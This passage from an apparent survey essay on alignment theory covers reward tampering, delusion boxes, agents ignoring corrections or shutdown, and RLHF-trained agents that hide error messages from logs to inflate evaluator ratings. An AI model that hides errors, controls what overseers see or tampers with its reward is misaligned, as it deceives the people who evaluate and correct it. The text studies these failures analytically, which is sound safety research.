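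The last two agents in the table are uninfluenceable learners, and they do prepare. Everitt and colleagues call their methods direct learning and counterfactual reward functions. Under the paper's assumptions, a direct learner has a reason to affect what the user tells it only if this makes the user's answers more informative. That is usually welcome, but it could lead the agent to interrogate the user by force.

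### Corrections that the agent ignores

A more troubling objection is that an uninfluenceable learner may disregard a genuine correction. A direct learner needs a rule for how likely the user is to say each thing, given what the user wants and what the agent has done. It can't learn this rule from experience because it never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to supply the rule. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a sincere instruction as uninformative. In the extreme case, if the designers mistakenly assign zero prior probability to the user wanting rocks, the agent will fetch diamonds however often the user says "rocks".

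Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, made the same point about shutdown commands. An agent that is learning its values has reason to obey a shutdown command if the command carries information about which actions are valuable. Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes that reason.

A counterfactual learner does not need such a rule if it can learn how the user's corrections come about, but it can ignore corrections for another reason. Suppose its default policy is to wait beside the user, and it digs up a flower bed on its way to the diamonds. The user tells it to stop digging. The user would not have said this if the learner had waited, so the instruction has no bearing on the learner's goal.

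Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two designs. The agent would learn its goal by an uninfluenceable process but plan as if that process would never change, so it would have no motive to stop the user from replacing the process. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch to a process that follows the current reward function. I find this more promising than either design alone, though it works only if the user notices the problem in time.

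Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make it unriggable, designers must settle a great deal in advance, which they hoped to avoid by having the agent learn. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a general result that agents which simply maximise expected reward in a POMDP will not reliably accept correction, so designers cannot rely on plain reward maximisation instead.

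All the uninfluenceable designs also assume that there is a stable answer to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) questions this, because people's preferences change and an AI system can change them. In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to if he came to believe them. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment gets a reward of −100 the first time it shows him one and +100 each time after that, so over more than two steps it converts him. A system that sticks to Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone, but if he already believes the theories when it starts, it will keep showing him more of them indefinitely. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each either rewarded influence that the person might not want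 or was so cautious that in many situations the system could do nothing.

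## Tampering with the sensor, and rewards computed from a model of the world

Even when an agent's goal is settled, faking the evidence of success may be easier than succeeding. Ring and Orseau studied an extreme case in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), in which an agent can rewrite everything it observes. They divided the world into an inner environment, which produces an observation oₑ, and a delusion box, which turns it into the observation o that reaches the agent:

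o = d(oₑ)

The agent sets the box's program, d, as part of its action. The box initially passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at any step without penalty.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents. All of them maximise expected utility over the histories that might follow their actions, but they differ in what counts as utility:

| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the delusion box |
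|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward between 0 and 1, which arrives as part of the observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Outputs the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Outputs a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | A history that it considered improbable beforehand | Does not use it consistently |

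At first, the reward-seeking agent is not sure that it has a box. If P is the probability it assigns to having one, and r̄ is the average reward it would earn honestly, then using the box is worth at least P and not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better once P is above 1/(2 − r̄), which is 2/3 when r̄ is 0.5.

The goal-seeking agent needs less confidence, because its utility halves with each step it takes to reach the goal. If actually reaching the goal takes five steps and the box can fake success in one, the agent uses the box when P is above 2^(1 − 5), or 1/16. The prediction-seeking agent shuts out the real world because it is harder to predict, like the robot that avoids surprise by leaving its camera off.

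The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out possible environments. The box outputs only what the agent sets it to output, so its output cannot help the agent distinguish between the many environments that contain such a box. Only observations from the inner environment can do that, and using the box would block them.

Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not complete proofs. The last result concerns an agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. That result is also of limited use to designers, because an agent that seeks only knowledge has no reason to do a task such as cleaning a floor.

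A deluded agent can still be active. The reward-seeking agent changes only the reward, so it still sees everything else. Ring and Orseau also considered worlds that can overwrite the agent's program. In a special case, where the only alternative program earns nothing, the best behaviour for a reward-seeking agent is the same as for an agent whose sole goal is to preserve its own program. This is because the reward-seeking agent already receives the highest possible reward at every step, and would lose it only if its program were overwritten.

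### Paths from actions to rewards

Everitt and colleagues look for such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are networks of arrows without loops. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for all other variables. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one variable can affect another. An arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value of the variable where the arrow starts when it makes the decision.

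An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. In a diagram, this requires a path of arrows from a decision, through the event, to a reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee that the agent has the goal, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

When the cleaning robot's reward depends on its camera image, two paths lead from its action to the reward:

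action → mess → image → reward

action → camera setting → image → reward

The designers want the robot to use the first path, but the second, sensor tampering, also works. If the reward depended directly on the mess, the image could affect the reward only by informing the robot's later actions, so the robot's only reason to influence the image would be to make it more informative.

Everitt and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent can tamper with its view. The agent sees only four tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in a goal area. Each time it steps on a special tile, a fake diamond appears in one of the four positions in its view and stays there as the agent moves. Trying to add a fifth removes them all. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

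An agent that shares its sensor with the reward function has some reason not to tamper with the sensor, because it may need the information. Under the image-based reward, the cleaning robot can expect −1.5 with its lens uncovered and 0 with it covered. But suppose the robot also uses the camera to find its charger, and would lose 2 on average if it couldn't see. Covering the lens would then give it −2, so it does better leaving the lens uncovered. If the designers give the reward function a separate camera, the robot can cover that one, keep its own view clear and get 0 again.

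Sharing a sensor is therefore only a partial safeguard, because it fails when the agent can change just the part that affects its reward, as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent does.

### Which facts are worth observing

The same diagrams can show whether an agent could benefit from knowing something. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for an agent that makes a single decision. The test adds an arrow from a variable X to the decision, then checks for paths between X and any reward the decision can affect, whichever way the arrows along them point. Observing X can be valuable only if at least one of these paths is open, given the decision and everything else the agent observes.

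A known variable W blocks a path if it is in the middle of a chain (X → W → Y) or is a common cause (X ← W → Y). A common effect (X → W ← Y) instead blocks the path unless the agent knows W or something that W affects. Having every path blocked is called d-separation.

If every path is blocked, X has no value in any decision problem that fits the diagram. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved that if at least one path is open, X has value in at least one such problem, so the test cannot be improved using the diagram alone.

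Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and this affects their grades. Gender affects none of these, so it isn't worth observing. The school is worth observing, and once the university knows it, race would add nothing, because race affects grades only through the school.

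The test gives the expected answer for the cleaning robot. If the reward depends on the floor, a path leads from the initial mess to the reward, so the mess may be worth observing. If the reward depends on the image and the lens is covered, the mess has no effect on the image, so the robot gains nothing by knowing about the mess.

The test covers only facts that the decision does not affect, since otherwise the added arrow would create a loop. It also cannot detect a reason to avoid information because, like Good's theorem, it assumes that looking changes only the agent's knowledge. To represent a penalty for seeing a mess, designers have to treat looking as a decision that affects the reward.

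### Rewarding the right history

One remedy for sensor tampering is to base the reward on the whole history, which includes the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues show that a history-based reward can solve the problem whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. The agent gets reward for as long as it follows that policy. In the grid world, it could get reward only if it steps up, steps right and then stops, which puts the real diamond in the goal area.

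This proves that a suitable reward exists, but not that it is useful. Designers who already know the right policy don't need a reward, because they can program the agent to follow that policy. Designers usually want to reward success and let the agent find its own way to achieve it, which is hard when the agent can influence the evidence of success.

The condition can also fail. In an unpredictable or unfamiliar world, a policy can be reliable only if the observations carry some information about the task. A history-based reward offers no protection if the agent replaces the reward function, because the old function can no longer penalise the agent.

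The conditional expectation r(h) = E[R(s) | h] is a more practical history-based reward because the designers don't need to know the best policy to define it. But it depends on an accurate model of the world and the camera, which the agent has to learn in most realistic settings.

### Hibbard's two steps

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that the agent first infer a model of the world from its history and then compute utility from the model. Hibbard compares this with caring about pet dogs, whose owner can judge that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy even when they are out of sight and silent. Watching a film does not change this judgement, because the owner knows the film is make-believe.

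In the first step, the agent selects the model q that best combines a good fit to its history with simplicity:

q₀ = the q that maximises P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|)

where |q| is the length of the model when written as a program. In the second step, the agent considers each sequence z of hidden states that might lie behind its history, and averages their utilities:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z)

This is the same kind of conditional expectation as r(h), computed with a learned model. A pleasant observation raises it only if the observation is evidence of a good state.

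Hibbard's main example is a world of three on–off variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s depends on the previous r and v, except that it flips at random 1% of the time. The agent sees s and v but not r, and earns a reward of 1 each time it guesses r correctly. It can also use a delusion box to replace what it sees.

The agent first learns the model during a training period. It can infer that a third variable exists because its observations usually repeat every seven steps, which is too long a cycle for two on–off variables. The position in the cycle is also preserved while the box is on, so something the agent can't see must be storing it.

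Hibbard proved that this agent will not use the box. Since r always equals the previous value of s, an agent that watches s guesses correctly every time. If it uses the box for one step, it has to predict s instead of observing it, and its next guess is right only 99% of the time. The longer it uses the box, the closer its guesses come to chance. Fake observations cannot make up for this loss, because the agent earns utility for matching r, not for what it sees.

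The proof covers a narrow case. The agent's actions do not affect the hidden variables, so it can only guess at the world and never improve it. The proof also depends on the random flips, because in a fully predictable world an agent with an accurate model no longer needs its sensors, and so has no reason either to avoid the box or to use it. Hibbard acknowledges that these are examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

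Hibbard's proposal was one of several alternatives to the reward signal in AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proved to be optimal but impossible to compute. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rigorously defines a general class of utility functions for such agents, but this definition does not determine which function designers should choose.

### Reading the agent's beliefs

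Everitt and colleagues treat Hibbard's proposal as a belief-based reward and ask when it prevents sensor tampering. One difficulty is that the agent's model may change. Suppose a model stores 90% confidence in state 1 and 10% in state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and further training reverses the order, so that the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still uses the old order will reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed.

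An agent that accounts for this when planning may try to preserve its current model, even if further training would make the model more accurate. This is another way for an agent to gain by not learning. The agent can avoid the problem if it can update its reward function to match the new model.

Alternatively, designers can build an agent that plans as if its model will never change. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its model if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

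Even then, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly, which a stable model makes possible but does not guarantee. If it mistakes some belief states for success, the agent may steer itself into those states and get reward without succeeding, just as it could by forging the sensor's picture.

The beliefs must also contain the relevant information, and they cannot contain more than the history reveals. If no observation ever depends on whether there is dirt behind a cupboard, a model trained to predict observations does not need to represent that dirt. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when the task is clearly complete, which encourages it to gather evidence. But this reward is not linear in the agent's beliefs, so the agent may give up some reward to gain certainty that has no practical use.

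The conditions hold in the grid world. The agent sees the real diamonds before it tapes any pictures to its lens, and it can remove the pictures later. A model that predicts future observations therefore has to track where the real diamonds are.

Trained agents may not have such accurate models. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simple simulated tasks such as controlling a pole on a moving cart. Each system compresses its observations into a latent state, a list of numbers that should describe the present situation, and learns to predict how this state will change.

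Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave each model a recorded sequence of actions and compared its predicted latent states with those it inferred from the actual observations. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their predictions were poor after only a few steps. On the cart task, the predictions of models trained on images diverged from the true trajectory within 0.6 seconds.

The latent states contained much of the relevant information. Separate networks trained to read them recovered positions with 0–7% of an uninformative baseline's error in most conditions, and velocities with 3–22%. A reward function could therefore use the cart's current position. But an agent that chose actions by scoring its model's forecasts would often score futures that would not happen. The researchers also trained the reading networks on the true states, which designers do not have for facts their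 sensors miss.

Agents that can pursue many goals may need better models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent's choices determine an approximate model of its environment. In the proof, the agent can succeed in two ways. It can take action a and then make a certain event happen at most k times in n attempts, or take action b and then make it happen more than k times. Its first action shows which it treats as more achievable. If n is 100 and the agent's choice changes when k is about 30, the event has a probability of about 0.3.

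The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the model recovered from an agent is more accurate if the agent can handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the world or choose at random, although random choices make the recovered model less accurate. The result is consistent with the poor predictions of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, because each of those agents had learned a single task.

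The theorem provides limited help for a belief-based reward. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, it doesn't show how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does so at all. It also doesn't show whose concepts the recovered model uses.

### Pointing at things in a learned model

Even if the designers can read every variable in an accurate model, they still have to identify the ones that represent a mess. Hibbard's utility function starts with a specification, such as a description or a set of pictures, which the agent matches to some part of the model it has learned. The agent fails or keeps searching if nothing matches, and it pursues the wrong goal if the wrong thing matches.

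Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, call this the problem of generalizable environmental goals. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor et al. (2016) describe a system that should put food in a room. It learns from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food is there. Three situations could follow:

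| Situation | What the system observes now | What it could observe later |
|---|---|---|
| A: a real sandwich | Signs of a sandwich | A sandwich from every angle |
| B: a printed picture, a rock on the scale and a deceived person | Signs of a sandwich | Paper, if it moves the camera |
| C: a delusion box | Signs of a sandwich | The same as in A, whatever it does |

The training data fit all three. Taylor et al. suggest choosing a state G in which there is certainly a sandwich, perhaps because a person has just put one there, and rewarding states that resemble it:

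U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖²

Here φ summarises a state in a few numbers. If designers choose φ to predict future observations well, φ should distinguish A from B, because moving the camera would produce different observations in the two states. But φ would not distinguish A from C, because a good enough delusion box makes all future observations the same in both.

Taylor et al. therefore propose that φ should also change slowly. Just before the system enters the delusion box, it can still see that there is no sandwich, so φ is far from its value in A. If φ cannot jump, it must still be far from that value just after the system enters.

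They present this as an idea that needs more work. An obvious difficulty is that putting a real sandwich in an empty room also changes the situation quickly, so a rule against sudden changes has to allow some and forbid others.

### What people labelled as a bridge

Demski's post *Stable Pointers to Value II* compares three ways to teach a system what counts as building a bridge. The simplest is to train a classifier on camera images. The system could then fool the classifier by playing a video of a bridge in front of its camera. Designers can add this trick to the training data as a negative example, but they cannot anticipate every trick, especially if the system keeps learning while the classifier stays the same.

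Another approach, close to Hibbard's, trains a model of the world only to predict well and trains a separate classifier to recognize which states of the model contain a properly built bridge. This classifier can reject a trick that no one anticipated, because the trick does not involve building a bridge. If the model later changes, designers can retrain the classifier on the original examples, which also addresses the problem of beliefs changing format.

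But people label the examples, and the labelling is part of the world that the system models. The classifier might therefore learn "the situations that people labelled as bridges for this system" instead of "bridges". This hypothesis always fits the training data at least as well as the intended one, because it also predicts labelling mistakes. Extra negative examples cannot rule it out, because it predicts their labels correctly too.

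A possible reply is that learning systems favour simple hypotheses, and the wrong hypothesis is less simple because it has to describe the labelling as well as the bridges. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) gives some support to this kind of reply. It shows that data alone cannot identify the true hidden variables, because several sets of them can fit the data equally well. But what a network learns also depends on its bias towards simple functions, its training tasks and its architecture.

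Simplicity may not be enough, however. Suppose people label rooms as clean or messy and get 3% of them wrong, always because they overlook dirt under rugs. The intended hypothesis, which is about real messes, has to treat these mistakes as random errors, and this adds about 0.19 bits per label to its total description length. A hypothesis about the labels might make no errors but take 20 more bits to describe. After 100 labels, the intended hypothesis still has a slightly shorter total description, because the mistakes have added only 19.4 bits. After 200 labels, they have added 38.8 bits, and the hypothesis about the labels has the shorter one. When mistakes are this regular, more careful labelling helps, but collecting more labels makes the problem worse.

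Demski's third option is to ask people to evaluate hypotheses. They could classify imaginary cases on which the two hypotheses differ, such as a bridge in a world where nobody labels anything. But the system would then have to explain its model in terms people understand, which Demski regards as a hard problem in its own right.

One commenter suggests that the second approach may be nearly right and might work with more human-like concepts or a better understanding of reference. The reply is sympathetic but says that fixing such failures seems to require changing how the system gets feedback.

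### Whether two models share a concept

The approaches so far assume that the system's model contains something that corresponds to what people care about. Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* questions this assumption. People care about things such as trees and other people's happiness. These are latent variables in people's own models of the world, meaning that people infer them and never observe them directly. Some latent variables correspond to nothing real. If someone cares about the happiness of ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for that person.

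An AI that uses a person's model of the world will make the same mistakes as the person, but a better model may have no variable for the thing the person cares about. Wentworth still sees hope in some cases. Even an alien could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like.

A follow-up post, *Clarifications/Variations*, describes a way to avoid listing everything people value. A system could have the simple goal of cooperating with "human goals" while knowing little about what they are. This goal would be shorter to specify, but designers would still have to make "human goals" refer to the right thing.

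Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that, under certain conditions, a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. In each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent variable's value is known. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that each of X₁ and X₂ is enough on its own to determine it.

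For example, temperature is a natural latent for two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from either part, and once you know it, the details of one part give you no information about the other.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's variable determines it, whatever variable Bob uses. Bob's variable has to carry all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and by redundancy, that includes Alice's variable. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so his variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's variable only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the theorem.

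This partially answers the dilemma, because it identifies concepts that a better model cannot lose as long as its predictions agree. But natural latents do not always exist, and many things people care about may not qualify. If X₁ is the left half of the cleaning robot's room and X₂ is the right half, then whether the lights are on could be a natural latent, because either half reveals it. But a mess on the left may leave no trace on the right, so whether the room has a mess is not a natural latent.

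## When the observer is a person

Many AI systems get their reward from people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators compare two examples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the system is then trained to score well on that model. Evaluators who see only part of what happened have to guess the rest, so the system can gain reward by controlling what they find out.

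Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this training rewards. Call a complete sequence of states a run, x, and let G(x) be its true total reward. The evaluator sees only some observations of the run, o(x), such as a log file, and has a belief B(x′ | o) about which run produced them. To the evaluator, the run appears to be worth

G_obs(x) = Σ B(x′ | o(x)) · G(x′)

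where the sum is over all possible runs x′. The model assumes that evaluators usually choose the run that appears better, and do so more reliably when the gap is large:

Pr(evaluator prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[G_obs(x) − G_obs(y)]))

β measures how reliable the evaluator is. If each state always produces the same observation, the reward model learns G_obs, up to a constant, given unlimited comparisons. Training therefore favours the policy with the highest J_obs(π) = E[G_obs(x)], while the designers want the one with the highest J(π) = E[G(x)].

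G_obs is an average over possible runs, much like the history-based reward r(h), which favours the same policies as the true reward. But r(h) uses the agent's whole history, including its actions. Evaluators see only their own observations, so what they should believe about a run depends on the agent's policy, which they don't know. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs would equal J if the evaluator knew the policy and reasoned perfectly. Such an evaluator could score the policy by its average result without observing anything.

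### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can rate a run too highly or not highly enough. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

E⁺(x) = max(0, G_obs(x) − G(x))

E⁻(x) = max(0, G(x) − G_obs(x))

Let Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) be the averages of these errors over the runs that policy π produces. Two kinds of misbehaviour follow, each relative to a reference policy, which here is a truly optimal one:

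- Deceptive inflation raises both the overestimation error, Ē⁺, and the apparent value, J_obs.
- Overjustification lowers both the underestimation error, Ē⁻, and the true value, J.

Overjustification can be harmful even though it corrects a mistake. Lang and colleagues give the example of a student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could report on the past week in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but instead spends the whole hour on the report. The adviser learns more about the student's work but helps less with it.

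Their main theorem concerns a policy π that has the highest J_obs but is not truly optimal. Compared with any truly optimal policy π* that does not also have the highest J_obs, π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the fact that E⁺(x) − E⁻(x) = G_obs(x) − G(x) for every run, so that on average

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Since π has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, the right side is larger for π. The left side must be larger too, so π causes more overestimation or less underestimation than π*. The theorem does not show how much true reward π loses, and it applies whether or not the agent intends to mislead anyone.

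### A log with missing errors

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can keep error messages out of it. If the agent does this, a failed CUDA installation looks the same to the evaluator as stopping after the driver was installed.

Suppose the driver alone is worth 1 and both installations together are worth 11. If CUDA fails, the total is −4 when the log shows the error and −5 when the agent hides it. An evaluator who sees only the driver in the log, and thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely, values the run at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

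The table compares the agent's options when CUDA has a 50% chance of installing and the evaluator's suspicion is 50%, and then when the chance is 10% and the suspicion is 90%:

| | True value (50%, 50%) | Apparent value (50%, 50%) | True value (10%, 90%) | Apparent value (10%, 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
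| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the CUDA installation has an even chance of succeeding, the agent should attempt it and log any errors, but RLHF teaches it to hide them. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.5. If the human's suspicion exceeds 5/6, a silent log looks worse to the human than a visible failure, so the agent does best to log its errors. In simulations, the trained agent switched to logging errors at the threshold the theory predicts.

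When CUDA will probably fail, the agent should stop after the driver. But the suspicious evaluator takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so the agent attempts the installation anyway with full logging, which is overjustification. No level of suspicion would make the agent stop, because a hidden failure produces the same log as stopping, while a success looks much better. Trying CUDA and hiding errors therefore always has a higher apparent value than stopping.

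In another of the paper's examples, the agent learns the wrong policy however evaluators judge the observations. Two outcomes look alike, one good and one bad, and the action that can produce the good one sometimes produces a third, mediocre outcome instead. If evaluators prefer how the first two look, the agent learns the action that always produces the bad outcome, because that guarantees the preferred appearance. If they don't, it learns to aim for the mediocre outcome.

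### Modelling what the evaluator believes

An evaluator judges what they believe happened, but ordinary RLHF treats the judgement as being about what actually happened. Designers who know the evaluator's beliefs can correct for this by looking for a reward function that, given those beliefs, explains the judgements.

Even then, the judgements reveal only averages over the runs that the evaluator considers possible. Lang and colleagues describe what remains unknown with two linear maps. Γ turns a reward on states into a total for each run, and B turns these totals into the evaluator's average for each observation. The judgements determine the true totals, up to a constant, exactly when

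ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

The left side is the set of changes to the totals that some reward on states could produce (im Γ) and that average to zero for every observation (ker B). These changes would not affect the evaluators' choices, so the true reward can be recovered only if the set contains nothing but zero.

The CUDA example fails this condition. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent chose the option that hides errors. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely. Adding 100 to the reward for success with the option and subtracting 100 from the reward for success without it would leave every judgement the evaluator makes unchanged, but would give the agent a strong reason to hide errors.

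In a similar example that satisfies the condition, the agent installs Python and then either skips NumPy, a library for numerical work, or installs it without leaving a message. When the log is silent, the evaluator believes with probability 0.9 that NumPy was installed. The value of skipping NumPy can be worked out from the other logs, which are unambiguous. If the silent log appears to be worth 4.5 more than skipping, installing NumPy must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 more.

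Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated evaluators in four settings. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the judgements in that setting did not determine the reward. They also proved that when the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals.

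Real evaluators don't have a probability for every possible run. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes their beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In a 2017 simulation, evaluators watching a video sometimes approved of a hand that was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball. Designers who knew that the evaluators believed this could count the approval as approval of grasping.

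The true return is recoverable in this model if the evaluator's beliefs about the available observations linearly span all the combinations of features that can occur. Designers don't need to know the evaluator's exact features. They can use a different set that translates linearly into the evaluator's, as long as it also meets this condition. Lang and Forré suggest looking for such a set inside a large AI model, but leave this to future experiments.

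Evaluators can also be wrong about things that a camera wouldn't show. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF goes wrong in the same way when people cannot predict the consequences of what they judge, and proposes simulating those consequences so that people can judge in hindsight. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers mistakes about the agent's abilities. An evaluator who expects the trained agent to follow a quick but dangerous path perfectly may prefer that path, and so teach a clumsier agent to take a path it can't manage. In the paper's human study, changing participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. A model of the evaluator would therefore have to include beliefs about the agent as well as the scene.

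### An assistant that shares the person's goals

The trouble so far comes from rewarding the agent for a person's opinion of the result. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, asked whether an assistant would still restrict what a person sees if both received the same true reward. In their model, only the person knows which reward function applies, and each may see things the other can't. A pair of policies, one for the assistant and one for the person, is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected reward.

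An assistant's action is observation interference if another action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but give the person a strictly more informative observation under Blackwell's ordering.

Sharing the reward can remove the motive for hiding errors. Suppose the assistant tries to install CUDA, with a 50% chance of success, on a machine that keeps no log by default. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. With a log, the person runs the experiment only after a success, for an average of 0.5. The assistant shares this reward, so it turns logging on.

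Emmons and colleagues proved that if the person's observations reveal everything the assistant observes, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference. But an assistant may have private information. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other software. The person will install one version from the list, and the reward is 1 if it is compatible and 0 if it isn't. The assistant cannot send a message, but it can remove versions from the list.

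If the list has four versions and one is compatible, a person choosing at random succeeds a quarter of the time. If the assistant removes the other three, the person always succeeds. Each removal counts as interference because it hides whether that version is available, yet every optimal pair of policies includes all three removals.

An assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers for a job, and the assistant will choose one for a later job. The later computer can be built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and choosing the right type is worth 10. If both computers on offer now are CPU machines from different makers, the person's favourite is worth 1, and the assistant learns nothing about GPUs from the choice.

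The assistant can make one of the machines look like a GPU machine and see whether the person picks it. If every preference is equally likely, this trick lowers the expected reward from the first choice from 1 to 0.5 but raises the expected reward from the second from 5 to 10. The person could instead use the choice between makers as a code for "GPU" or "CPU", but only if the two had agreed on the code. The incentive to use the trick disappears if they can talk to each other.

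Finally, an assistant may interfere because people make mistakes. In this example, a person must choose one of two options for a command. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual shows which is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. The person chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected value). With β = 1, the results are:

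| What the person reads | Apparent value of the better option | Chance of choosing it | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 or 7 | 73% or 99.9% | 3.862 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.928 |

The summary does slightly better because it hides the cases where the choice matters little, which are the ones where this person is careless. Emmons and colleagues also suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include that effect. The summary's advantage depends on how often the person errs. At β = 0.1, where choices are much closer to random, the manual gives 2.60 and the summary 2.39.

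### Good's theorem for two cooperating parties

The filtered list of CUDA versions seems to contradict Good's theorem, since giving the person less information makes both parties better off. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. If the person knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, the filtered list shows which versions are both available and compatible, while the full list shows only which are available. Adding noise to either list cannot produce the other, so neither is more informative in Blackwell's sense, and the filtering policy does not count as interference.

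Every such game provably has an optimal pair in which the assistant never interferes at the level of whole policies. If the assistant's policy did interfere, a more informative policy with the same effects on the world could replace it. The person could then add noise to the better observations and act as before, so the expected reward would be unchanged. The proof rules out an endless series of improvements by choosing, at each step, an optimal policy that leaves the person with the least uncertainty about the state.

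The argument extends Savage's point that people are free to ignore what they observe, but it holds only if the person can play their part in the best joint plan. The person choosing a computer looks only at the immediate reward, and the reader of the manual makes errors. In both examples, the assistant can therefore have reason to interfere even at the level of whole policies, much as Neth's Ann has reason to avoid a coin toss she might misinterpret.

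A shared reward also doesn't guarantee that the person stays in control. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied an assistant that can act, shut itself down or wait for a person's approval. In one example, it has code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives these rewards:

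| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version running | 3 | −5 |
| New version running | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to approve only when the new version is running, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Under the best plan, the assistant runs old-version code without asking, which happens half the time, and waits only with new-version code. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

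Garber and colleagues found that more information or communication never lowers the best expected reward that the person and the assistant can achieve together. But giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a repeated problem of this kind, in which the assistant's decision to ask can inform the person.

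When people have competing interests, even the guarantee about reward fails. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes an attacker, a defender and an AI that tries to help the defender. If the AI knows that the defender is strong, it will prove this to the attacker, who then stays away. The attacker therefore takes the AI's silence as a sign that the defender is weak. The defender can do worse on average than with no AI, unless the AI can commit in advance to revealing nothing.

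### How much to hide

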